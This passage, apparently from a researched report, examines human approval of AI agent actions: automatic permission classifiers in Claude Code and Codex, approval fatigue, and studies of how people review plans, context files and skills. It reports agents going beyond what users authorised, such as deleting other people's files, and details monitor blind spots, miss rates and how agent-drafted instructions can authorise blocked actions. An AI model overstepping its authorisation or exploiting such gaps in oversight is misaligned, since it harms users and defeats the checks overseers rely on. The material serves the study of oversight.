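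Agents offer some of the same safeguards as lawyers. Developers train agents to be helpful, and an agent will explain a clause as often as the user asks, with no hourly fee or career interest to influence it. It can also leave a full record of its commands, while few lawyers document their work as fully.

An AI agent owes its user no legal duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty* that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. An agent is not a legal person and has no assets to pay damages with. Its developer has assets, but may have different interests from the user. In the paper's example, a travel agent program books an expensive hotel affiliated with the company behind it and never mentions cheaper places with better reviews. The booking looks sensible, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

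Genasci Smith and colleagues would therefore place the duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, starting in regulated fields such as health care and finance. These companies would have to disclose commercial ties that could influence an agent's choices, and could not steer users towards their own products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would also need the user's affirmative consent before certain high-stakes actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to create this duty on their own, so it would require new laws or regulations. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense, but by August it was still a discussion draft.

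A duty of loyalty would help with the hotel more than with the legal records. The agent that drafted the purge had no conflict of interest but lacked the relevant legal knowledge, as a loyal adviser also can. Clients and ministers rely on the adviser's competence, liability for negligence and rival advisers to protect them from such mistakes. Rival advice is the easiest of these protections to provide for agents, since the manager could ask a second system or a colleague to look at the problem independently. Most products do not require this, so when she presses Accept, she is often relying on her own reading of the agent's draft, with no other advice.

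## The view that routine approvals should pass to an automatic check

A third group accepts much of the critics' complaint about hurried approvals but concludes that if a person approves hundreds of small actions without reading them, a second AI model should check most of them in her place.

### Why asking less often might be safer

Every permission prompt takes some attention, even when the command is harmless. Over a long session, the reviewer's attention declines as requests pile up, a problem known as approval fatigue that does not affect an automatic check. A prompt she approves out of habit interrupts her without protecting anyone.

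Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate does not by itself show that users click carelessly, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

The ways people avoid the prompts are better evidence. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had either used that setting or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the terminal version had written their own rules to let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that began with "python" or "node". Those programs run whatever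 code they are given, so the rules allowed practically everything.

OpenAI saw the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority allowed every command starting with "python". They argue that approval prompts create a risk because frustrated users switch to a mode in which the computer enforces no limits.

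The benefit of an automatic check therefore depends on what it replaces. Almost any check is an improvement for someone who has turned the prompts off, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

### How auto mode decides

For each action in auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules about what to allow, refuse or ask about. It sets aside very broad permissions, such as the "python" rule, which would otherwise let commands skip the check. Next, it lets through most actions that only read files and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.

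The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the case before deciding. In tests that Anthropic published in March 2026, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees, and Anthropic counted these blocks as false alarms. The second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent tried to go further than its user wanted, and the full process missed 17% of them.

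When Claude Code sends the request itself, the classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's commands and the CLAUDE.md context file. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because persuasive ones might lead it to a bad decision. It also does not receive the results of commands or the text of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the number or made it up, because it does not receive the results of earlier commands.

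By default, the classifier blocks many actions, including running code downloaded from the internet, releasing software to the public, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Anthropic lets users clear many of these blocks by describing the exact action they want. An explicit order to overwrite a project's shared history on a particular branch authorises the agent to do so, but "Clean up the repo" does not. By the same rule, the office manager's request to cut storage costs would not authorise a permanent purge.

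When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. According to Anthropic, auto mode resumes once the person approves the action in the prompt.

There are a few actions the classifier will not approve even if the user asks for them. The built-in rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending private code, passwords or other sensitive data somewhere it should not go. To do this anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add absolute rules of their own.

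In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted something the user had said too broadly. For example, it might treat permission for one action as permission for a similar one later. A model that takes over approvals must therefore still determine what a person has consented to, even when the person's words were vague.

### Where OpenAI puts the check

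OpenAI's Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run commands, but can't reach the internet. When Auto-review is on, a second agent reviews Codex's requests to go outside the sandbox.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. They went instead to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer method four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

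OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer sees the results of commands and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up. This gives it more evidence than Anthropic's classifier has, but also more text that could mislead it. Auto-review halts the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was refused, but the reviewer may still refuse it.

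The position of the sandbox boundary determines which actions are reviewed. If the office manager gave Codex permission to write in the shared folder, it could delete the legal records there without review, because the deletion would happen inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The researchers also say the reviewer should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

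### What happened in real sessions

The main evidence from everyday use comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement. The company took Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, from overwriting a scratch file to leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

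Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional, so the comparison was not randomised, and users may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest jobs. Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who uses auto mode for most of his work but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams. If many people did the same, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

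Another difficulty is that the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for milder reasons, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic also sells the product and designed the comparison. Auto mode plausibly helps, especially for people who barely read their prompts, but these figures can't show how much of the gap it caused. Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, which avoids self-selection, although the testers were not working on their own projects.

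In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), independent software developer Simon Willison agrees that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he wants more independent confirmation that it stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to the data or tools that could cause harm. In the office, that would mean keeping the legal records in a folder that the agent cannot open. This would protect them even if every reviewer, human or automatic, made a mistake, but somebody would have to know in advance which records need protecting.

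### Limits that nobody wrote down

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, independent researchers Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a Chinese coding agent. They gave the agents routine maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files, and compared each decision with an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch.

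All three checks approved many actions that were prohibited under the key. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. Under the key, the agent could delete only her own files, but it proposed deleting someone else's, and the check approved. When the researchers added the missing limit to the request, the check blocked the same action.

Across the tests, the checks approved far fewer forbidden actions and blocked fewer permitted ones when the limits were spelled out. When the limits were missing, stronger models and extra information about the files did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues also summarise an earlier stress test, which found that Claude Code's auto mode let through many actions outside the user's request.

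The benchmark was deliberately vague, so it seems a little unfair to blame a check for not enforcing a rule that nobody gave it, but real requests are vague too. To allow for this, Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The tests suggest that this caution often fails.

The office manager could tell Claude not to delete anything the law requires the firm to keep. Auto mode treats such an instruction as a reason to block. However, the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation at each check, so the limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long session and drops the message. A fixed rule in the settings is safer. Even if the message remains, the classifier would struggle to tell which files are legal records, because it usually can't see their contents.

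Yang and colleagues took their added limits from the answer key, so they tested only complete and correct limits. When an agent drafts its own instructions, the statement of what the user wants may be wrong.

### When the agent wrote the statement of intent

Suppose the agent drafts the instruction "Permanently delete every file in the shared folder that nobody has opened for a year", and the office manager sends it back as her own. Her message now describes an action the classifier would otherwise block, so the classifier could allow it. If it did, the firm would lose its records even though the check had worked as designed. A checking model may also share the drafting model's mistakes, but the problem would remain even if the checker compared actions with instructions perfectly.

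An agent's draft can reach the classifier in other ways. The classifier reads the same CLAUDE.md file as the agent, and Claude often writes the first version of that file, so an error in it can mislead both. The /auto-mode-setup command also has Claude Code draft a description of the services and storage locations that the classifier should trust, and sometimes rules as well. The user must accept or discard this draft as a whole, although she can edit the saved settings afterwards. If she accepts a draft that wrongly lists an outside storage service as trusted, the classifier will treat that service as part of her organisation.

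Anthropic has dealt with one version of this problem in Claude Code. When an agent delegates part of its job to a second agent, its instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. A classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's original request. This check depends on having that request as a separate standard, which is lost once the user approves instructions the AI drafted, because the draft then becomes the standard.

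### From approving actions to approving plans

Automatic checks leave people with fewer decisions, each covering more of the work. Anthropic's research on how people use Claude Code describes people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. One option on the plan approval screen switches the session straight to auto mode, which also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The office manager's approval of the plan may therefore be her last decision before the files are deleted. Under manual approval, a prompt to approve the delete command would have given her another chance to notice the mistake.

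Supporters can reply that people review plans more carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is unsurprising, since a plan is much easier to follow than a series of separate commands. If people's attention is limited, it makes sense to use it on plans.

The difference in rejection rates is encouraging, but it measures disagreement better than scrutiny. A plan contains many more choices than a single command, so there is more to dislike. Someone may send a plan back because she wants a different layout and never notice that it rests on a false assumption. People can also accept an agent's judgement on large questions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, a coin flip decided which option an analyst's agent was told to favour, and the 50 analysts chose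 that option 86% of the time. They were choosing how to analyse the data, the kind of decision this view would leave to people.

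## Whether people notice what is wrong in a draft

An analyst who accepts her agent's preferred method may have made no mistake, if the other method was no better. A draft that contains an error is a harder test of approval. Reviewers' approval protects them if they catch most serious errors, even when an agent wrote every word, but it protects them very little if they rarely catch such errors, however freely they gave it.

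### Two ways of relying too much on a machine

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation and monitoring work long before language models existed. A standard reference is *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 article by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in *Human Factors*. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarizes that older work and describes two forms of the bias. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they follow the system's advice when it is wrong.

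The office manager makes the first kind of error if she forgets the legal records because the plan doesn't mention them. She makes the second if she accepts the plan's claim that nobody needs the old files, even though she stored some of them herself for the auditors.

People are more likely to overlook a risk that an AI agent's draft instruction leaves out than a fault that a cockpit alarm fails to signal. A pilot knows roughly which faults the alarm covers, but nobody has told the manager approving the draft which risks the agent looked for.

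Bengio and colleagues say that people follow bad advice because they miss the signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. In a randomised experiment that they cite, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and those with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. Most agents make it easier to agree than to object, since users can accept a plan with one key press but have to work out what is wrong and type it to object.

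The strength of the bias also varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so a rate measured on one kind of draft may not hold for another.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic ran the largest controlled test of permission prompts, hiring 1,053 testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked with an AI agent in an environment built for the test. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

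The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused 6 and approved the other 110, so a person working alongside the classifier would have added very little.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and 20 of them are dangerous. At the testers' rate, people would stop about 3 of the 20, and the classifier would stop about 18. This difference would barely show in the overall approval rate. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of the requests, while one who caught only three dangerous requests and refused no harmless ones would approve 99.97%.

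The classifier would also block some harmless requests, about 40 if the 0.4% false alarm rate from Anthropic's March tests still holds. More than two-thirds of its blocks would then be mistakes. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

Testers also did worse later in a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, because about five in six testers missed the command when it came early.

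The 13.6% may not hold for ordinary work, because the testers were not protecting their own projects and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do any harm. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Anthropic sells the classifier, designed the study and used the kind of plainly dangerous command the classifier exists to block. An independent study with developers' own code might find a much smaller gap. Even so, developers four times as likely as the testers to stop such a command would still miss nearly half.

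A public browser game offers some weak support. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analyses 409,000 decisions by players who had to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player missed a third of the threats, a far smaller share than Anthropic's testers missed. But about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. In daily work nearly every command is harmless, so people have little reason to expect a threat.

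The game is more useful for comparing one threat with another. Players missed 11.7% of the blatantly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, but 35% of those that went beyond the agent's job, for example by reading stored passwords. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", a command that runs whatever script the project has saved under that name. Players approved this routine-looking command 64.7% of the time, even though a log just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside address.

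Players also blocked safe commands, including one that set the project to use an internal source for software packages, which they blocked 59% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

### Why a rejection is not a detection

In Anthropic's data, people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. Whether this protects them depends on which drafts they reject.

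Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain a serious flaw, *d* the share of flawed drafts that people reject, and *f* the share of sound drafts that they reject. The overall rejection rate is then *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*. Anthropic's 39% is this overall rate, and it is consistent with many values of *d*, the rate that matters for catching errors.

Suppose 20 of 100 plans are flawed. If people reject 39 of the 100, they could be rejecting all 20 flawed plans and 19 sound ones, or 39 sound plans and no flawed ones. Someone who rejected 39 plans at random would catch about 8 of the 20 flawed plans.

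Some rejections reflect taste, and others are only requests for edits, since people normally revise a plan in Claude Code by sending it back with comments. People can also approve a bad plan because it matches their request perfectly.

The same caution applies to the 3% rejection rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, it means 300 refusals, enough to include all 20 dangerous ones. The tester study is much stronger evidence than either rate because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous and could count how many people stopped it. Anthropic's figures for plans do not separate flawed plans from sound ones.

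### Plans that look right

An experiment on everyday assistants did separate them. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, with an agent that first wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could check and correct each action as the agent worked.

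Before the agent carried out each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans, since they all judged the same six. The last column covers only the 63 of them who also could not correct the agent's actions.

| Task | Plan | Participants who distrusted it | Correct results with no human help |
|---|---|---|---|
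| Currency exchange | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
| Alarm | Sound | 5% | 95% |
| Flight | Sound | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, about 13% of participants distrusted a flawed plan and the same share distrusted a sound one, so *d* and *f*, as defined above, were equal. Their objections therefore gave no information about which plans were flawed.

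That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because they were asked about the outcome. The flawed credit card plan often led to the right result anyway. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually went on to choose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions, so the people who distrusted it had reason to.

The currency task is the clearest case, because its plan always failed when nobody could edit it. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. About five in six people trusted the plan, even though a tutorial had explained this limit to everyone at the start. Comparing the plan with the request would not have revealed the problem, because the plan included both transactions. To see it, readers had to think about how the agent would carry out the step.

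He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans because they were plausible. Each plan had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Experience with language models made no clear difference to how well people judged the plans. People with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's finished work was correct.

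Letting participants edit the plans didn't solve the problem, and it made the plans slightly worse overall across the six tasks. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They occasionally repaired the currency plan, which raised its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%, but they also damaged plans that had nothing wrong with them. On a five-point quality scale, the alarm plan fell from 5 to an average of 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other, and the agent then set the alarms correctly less often.

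People did somewhat better when they could check each action. For the trip to Japan, this raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. An itinerary with specific dates and hotels is easy to compare with a request that lists dates and a maximum price.

The agent used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and the participants were online workers who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People spending their own money would probably check the plans more carefully. Newer models write better plans with fewer flaws, but the remaining flaws may be no easier to see. A reviewer who has read fifty good plans in a row also has less reason to search the next one for flaws.

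### Approving a plan to see what comes of it

Engineers at work also approve most plans, though they know far more about their own software than those participants knew about the agent. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes HULA, a system that the software company Atlassian built into Jira, its task tracker. HULA reads a task, picks the files to change and writes a plan for each. An engineer can edit the plan or ask for another, and HULA writes the code only after the engineer approves one.

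Over two months in 2024, engineers tried HULA on 663 tasks. It produced plans for 527 of them, and the engineers approved 433 of those plans (82%). The other 18% includes plans that the engineers abandoned, so it doesn't measure how many errors they found.

Later stages suggest that many of the approvals were provisional. HULA wrote code for 376 of the approved plans, but engineers submitted the code for colleagues to review in only 95 cases, and 56 of those changes were merged into the company's software. About one approved plan in eight therefore led to code that Atlassian kept by this route. Some of the losses were due to faults in the code rather than the plan, and the figures exclude any code that engineers copied elsewhere and finished by hand.

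In a survey of 109 people who had used HULA, 41% agreed that its plans accurately matched the task, and 36% agreed that the plans matched how they would have approached it. These figures are not directly comparable with the 82% approval rate, because the survey asked about HULA in general and the approval rate counts individual plans. But engineers probably approved many plans that they would not have called accurate.

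Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also ran HULA without human help on 369 tasks that Atlassian's engineers had already completed. In 15% of them, its uncorrected plan picked exactly the files that the engineers had changed. A plan can be reasonable and still touch different files, and HULA used GPT-4, which current models have long surpassed. Still, with uncorrected plans of that quality, an 82% approval rate means that the engineers either corrected many errors or let many through.

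The engineers often had good reason to approve a doubtful plan, because HULA only proposed code, which they could read and throw away. The practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed sometimes reasoned the same way, and six of them skimmed or hurried their reviews of plans. The habit becomes dangerous when the same person uses the same button to approve a plan whose results she cannot undo.

### Drafts that people can check from memory

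Doctors review AI-written drafts more effectively. Many now use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

This is a far better result than any of the studies of agents found, and it shows that people can catch errors in a machine's text. But the conditions were favourable, because the note described events the doctor had witnessed. She can compare the dose in the draft with the one she remembers prescribing. The manager reading a plan has no such memory, because the plan describes events that have not yet happened and files she may never have opened.

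Doctors also spend time editing drafts, an average of 4.5 minutes each in one simulation, and their edits suggest that they read closely. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revised names, doses and details of tests, any of which can change a note's meaning. They also turned long paragraphs into lists, moved information under different headings and cut repetition. Those changes make a note more useful, but a draft can be heavily edited in this way without being thoroughly checked.

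*For the record* reports that even doctors can find omissions particularly hard to spot, and that serious errors persisted in simulation studies. So a doctor who was present for the whole consultation can still miss what the draft leaves out. The office manager's missing exception for legal records is also an omission, and she starts out knowing less about the facts than the doctor does.

### What practice does to reviewers

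The tester study lasted a single session. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over a longer period as they reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The data covers 11,429 reviews, or about 29 per person.

As these reviewers gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they asked for changes less often. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines, and the reviewers whose comments fell most tended to have the largest increases in approvals. Reviews took about 3.5 times as long to arrive. Yu and colleagues think the work was waiting in a queue and that overloaded reviewers spent less time inspecting it.

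A general improvement in AI models doesn't easily explain the rise in approval of AI-written code, because approval rose with each reviewer's experience and not with the calendar date. Smaller code changes don't explain it either, since the typical change did not get smaller. The projects had also not become more lenient in general, since their approval of code written by people fell over the same period.

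A more favourable explanation may be that reviewers learn with practice which tasks an agent handles well and give it more of those, or write clearer requests. The changes they review would then deserve approval more often and need fewer comments, even if they were no smaller. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers missed, which can't be determined from approval rates.

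If the less favourable reading is right and reviewers' attention to code fades within a few dozen reviews, there is little reason to expect their attention to plans to last. Finished code is easier to check in one respect, because reviewers can run it and see what it does, whereas they can only read a plan. Nobody has yet tracked whether the 39% rejection rate for plans falls as people gain experience.

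Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6% within three months of getting AI support.

### Which drafts get real scrutiny

People scrutinize permission prompts the least. The prompts are frequent, nearly always harmless and often written in a way that obscures what the command will do. People still stop some of the openly destructive commands, especially if they expect trouble, but there is little evidence that a routine click late in a long session is a reliable safeguard.

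Reviewers give plans more attention, much of it to whether the plan matches the request and their own preferences. There is much less evidence that they catch flaws in how the agent will carry out a step, or in the facts the plan relies on. People readily accept flawed plans that are well organised and plausible, perhaps even more readily when they expect to inspect the result.

Review was most effective in these studies for clinical notes, where the reader had her own knowledge of the facts and the error was in the text. Reviewing draft instructions is sometimes similar. An engineer checking a context file for a project she built can spot a wrong test command as easily as a doctor spots a wrong dose, but someone new to the project cannot. None of these studies planted errors in a context file or a long specification, so how often people catch them there is unknown.

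The office manager would probably notice if the plan named the wrong folder. If the plan gave only a total of forty thousand unopened files, she would be less likely to notice that they included nine years of payroll records. She would have a better chance if the plan broke the total down by department, because she knows what the payroll department keeps and why.

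## Whether instructions written by AI are good instructions

If nearly all of an agent's drafts are sound, reviewers who approve them quickly and miss the occasional flaw do little harm. The most direct way to test the drafts is to compare how well an agent does the same job with its own draft and with either no draft or one written by a person. Most of this research is about software, where automatic tests can show whether the agent did the job.

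### Plans that help and plans that hurt

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how much the quality of a plan affects a coding agent's work. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, 21,120 times on real problems reported in public software projects, using four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan tells the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and check the patch. The other versions left out the plan, dropped or added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the plan every five steps. People wrote the standard plan, so the study doesn't show how often agents write bad plans.

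All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. But an incomplete plan could be worse than none, because leaving out a step can stop an agent from doing something sensible that it would have done unprompted. With no plan, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often wrote a test to reproduce the bug anyway, because they had learned to in training. When the plan left out this phase but listed the other three, they wrote such tests less often and fixed noticeably fewer bugs.

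Not all of the damage came from bad planning. With the reproduction phase removed, DeepSeek-R1 wrote malformed commands in 349 runs until the software ended the run, which is evidence more about that model than about plans.

Adding good advice didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues told the agents to run the project's existing tests at the start and the end. DeepSeek-V3 did worse, probably because the long test output distracted it from the bug. The standard plan also got in the way sometimes. Without the plan, each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with it, although only 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers allowed for random variation between runs. In those cases the model had followed the plan, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

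The agents often departed from the plan. Liu and colleagues scored each run on coverage (the share of planned phases the agent carried out), order (the share carried out in the right sequence) and fidelity (which falls when the agent adds phases of its own). The overall score is the cube root of their product. An agent that reads the code, patches it and stops gets 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs. Devstral-small often wrote the test first when told to patch first and test afterwards. Two of the models followed the plan more closely in the runs where they fixed the bug, but the other two showed no clear relationship between following the plan and fixing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four.

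Felder and colleagues cite research which found that the plans people prefer are not reliably the ones that help them carry out a task, so a reviewer can't assume that a plan is good because she likes it.

### Context files that repeat what the agent could look up

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) directly compares context files written by AI with those written by humans. It tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from twelve less familiar projects whose developers had written their own context files. Each agent worked with no file, with a file it had generated using its maker's recommended command and, for the 138 tasks, with the developers' file.

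The AI-written files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, which could easily be chance. They also raised the cost of each task by 20% and 23%, increases that are unlikely to be chance. The developers' files raised success by 2.4%, also within the range of chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. The only clear difference in success was that the developers' files did better than the AI-written ones (p = 0.038).

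The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned the package manager uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. The instructions led them to run more tests and read more of the project, which cost money without fixing more bugs. Three of the four models nearly always included a project overview in the files they wrote, but agents with an overview did not reach the relevant files sooner. This makes sense, because an agent that writes an overview by reading the code records what the next agent could find the same way. A developer can add information that isn't in the code, such as which of two test commands works. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out AI-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the project's other documents don't cover.

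That advice may be a little too strong. The study measured only whether the tests passed, so a rule such as "never write customers' names to the log" would not have improved the results. The models are also about a year old, though files by the stronger models in this study were not consistently better. Findings on time and token use also conflict. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of Codex-type agents in which context files saved both.

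### Skills that agents write for themselves

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens for a certain type of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, with 18 combinations of model and agent software. Skills that people had written or selected raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6 points), where models probably know more already. The longest skills hardly helped, although only five tasks had skills of that length.

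These gains are probably larger than most users would see. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that human-curated skills help substantially less when the agent has to decide which ones to load and pick them out from distracting alternatives.

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills. In one session, the agent studied the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

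| Agent and model | No skill | Skill the agent wrote | Skill people curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own skills than with none, but the quality of the writing doesn't explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues examined twelve Codex and Gemini runs and found that in ten of them the agent never opened the skill. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that should have gone into the task.

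When an agent did use its own skill, a wrong assumption in it could ruin the result. One task was to work out the mass of an object from a 3D scan. The agent's skill stated, as a "critical gotcha", that the measurements were in millimetres, and included a script that converted them. In both later runs, the agent used the script without questioning it and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this assumption. Ten days later, though, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. The units were therefore an open question, but the skill presented them as fact, so a reviewer who read it would have had no reason to suspect there was anything to decide.

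The best result for a self-written skill came from a task about a web page whose elements jumped around. The agent had written the skill inside the environment used for grading, and the skill listed the exact components at fault, so it was more like an answer key for that task than advice that could be reused on others.

Agents can write much better skills when they can test and revise them. *Skill∞* (2026) reports a method that optimises skills automatically. On the same benchmark, the method scored 60.7%, ahead of human-curated skills at 56.4%. Skills the agent wrote without this process scored 42.9%, again slightly below the score with no skill (45.5%).

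### Prompts improved against a score

Researchers first developed this approach for prompts. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022), Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues had a model propose many instructions for a task and kept the ones that worked best. The selected instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and on 17 of 21 in another.

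The aim is to find the prompt *p* with the highest average score over a set of examples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*S*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ *s*(*x*ᵢ, *M*(*p*, *x*ᵢ))

Here *M*(*p*, *x*ᵢ) is what the model produces on an example when it has the prompt, and *s* is the score for that result. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the methods differ mainly in how they search. GEPA, a widely studied method from 2025, works like this:

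1. Start with one prompt and a set of tasks that a program or another model can score.
2. Choose a prompt from the pool, run the working model with it on a small batch of tasks, and record the answers and scores.
3. Show this record to a second model, which considers what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Try the revised prompt on the same batch. If the average score goes up, test the prompt on a separate set of tasks and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
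5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average on the separate set.

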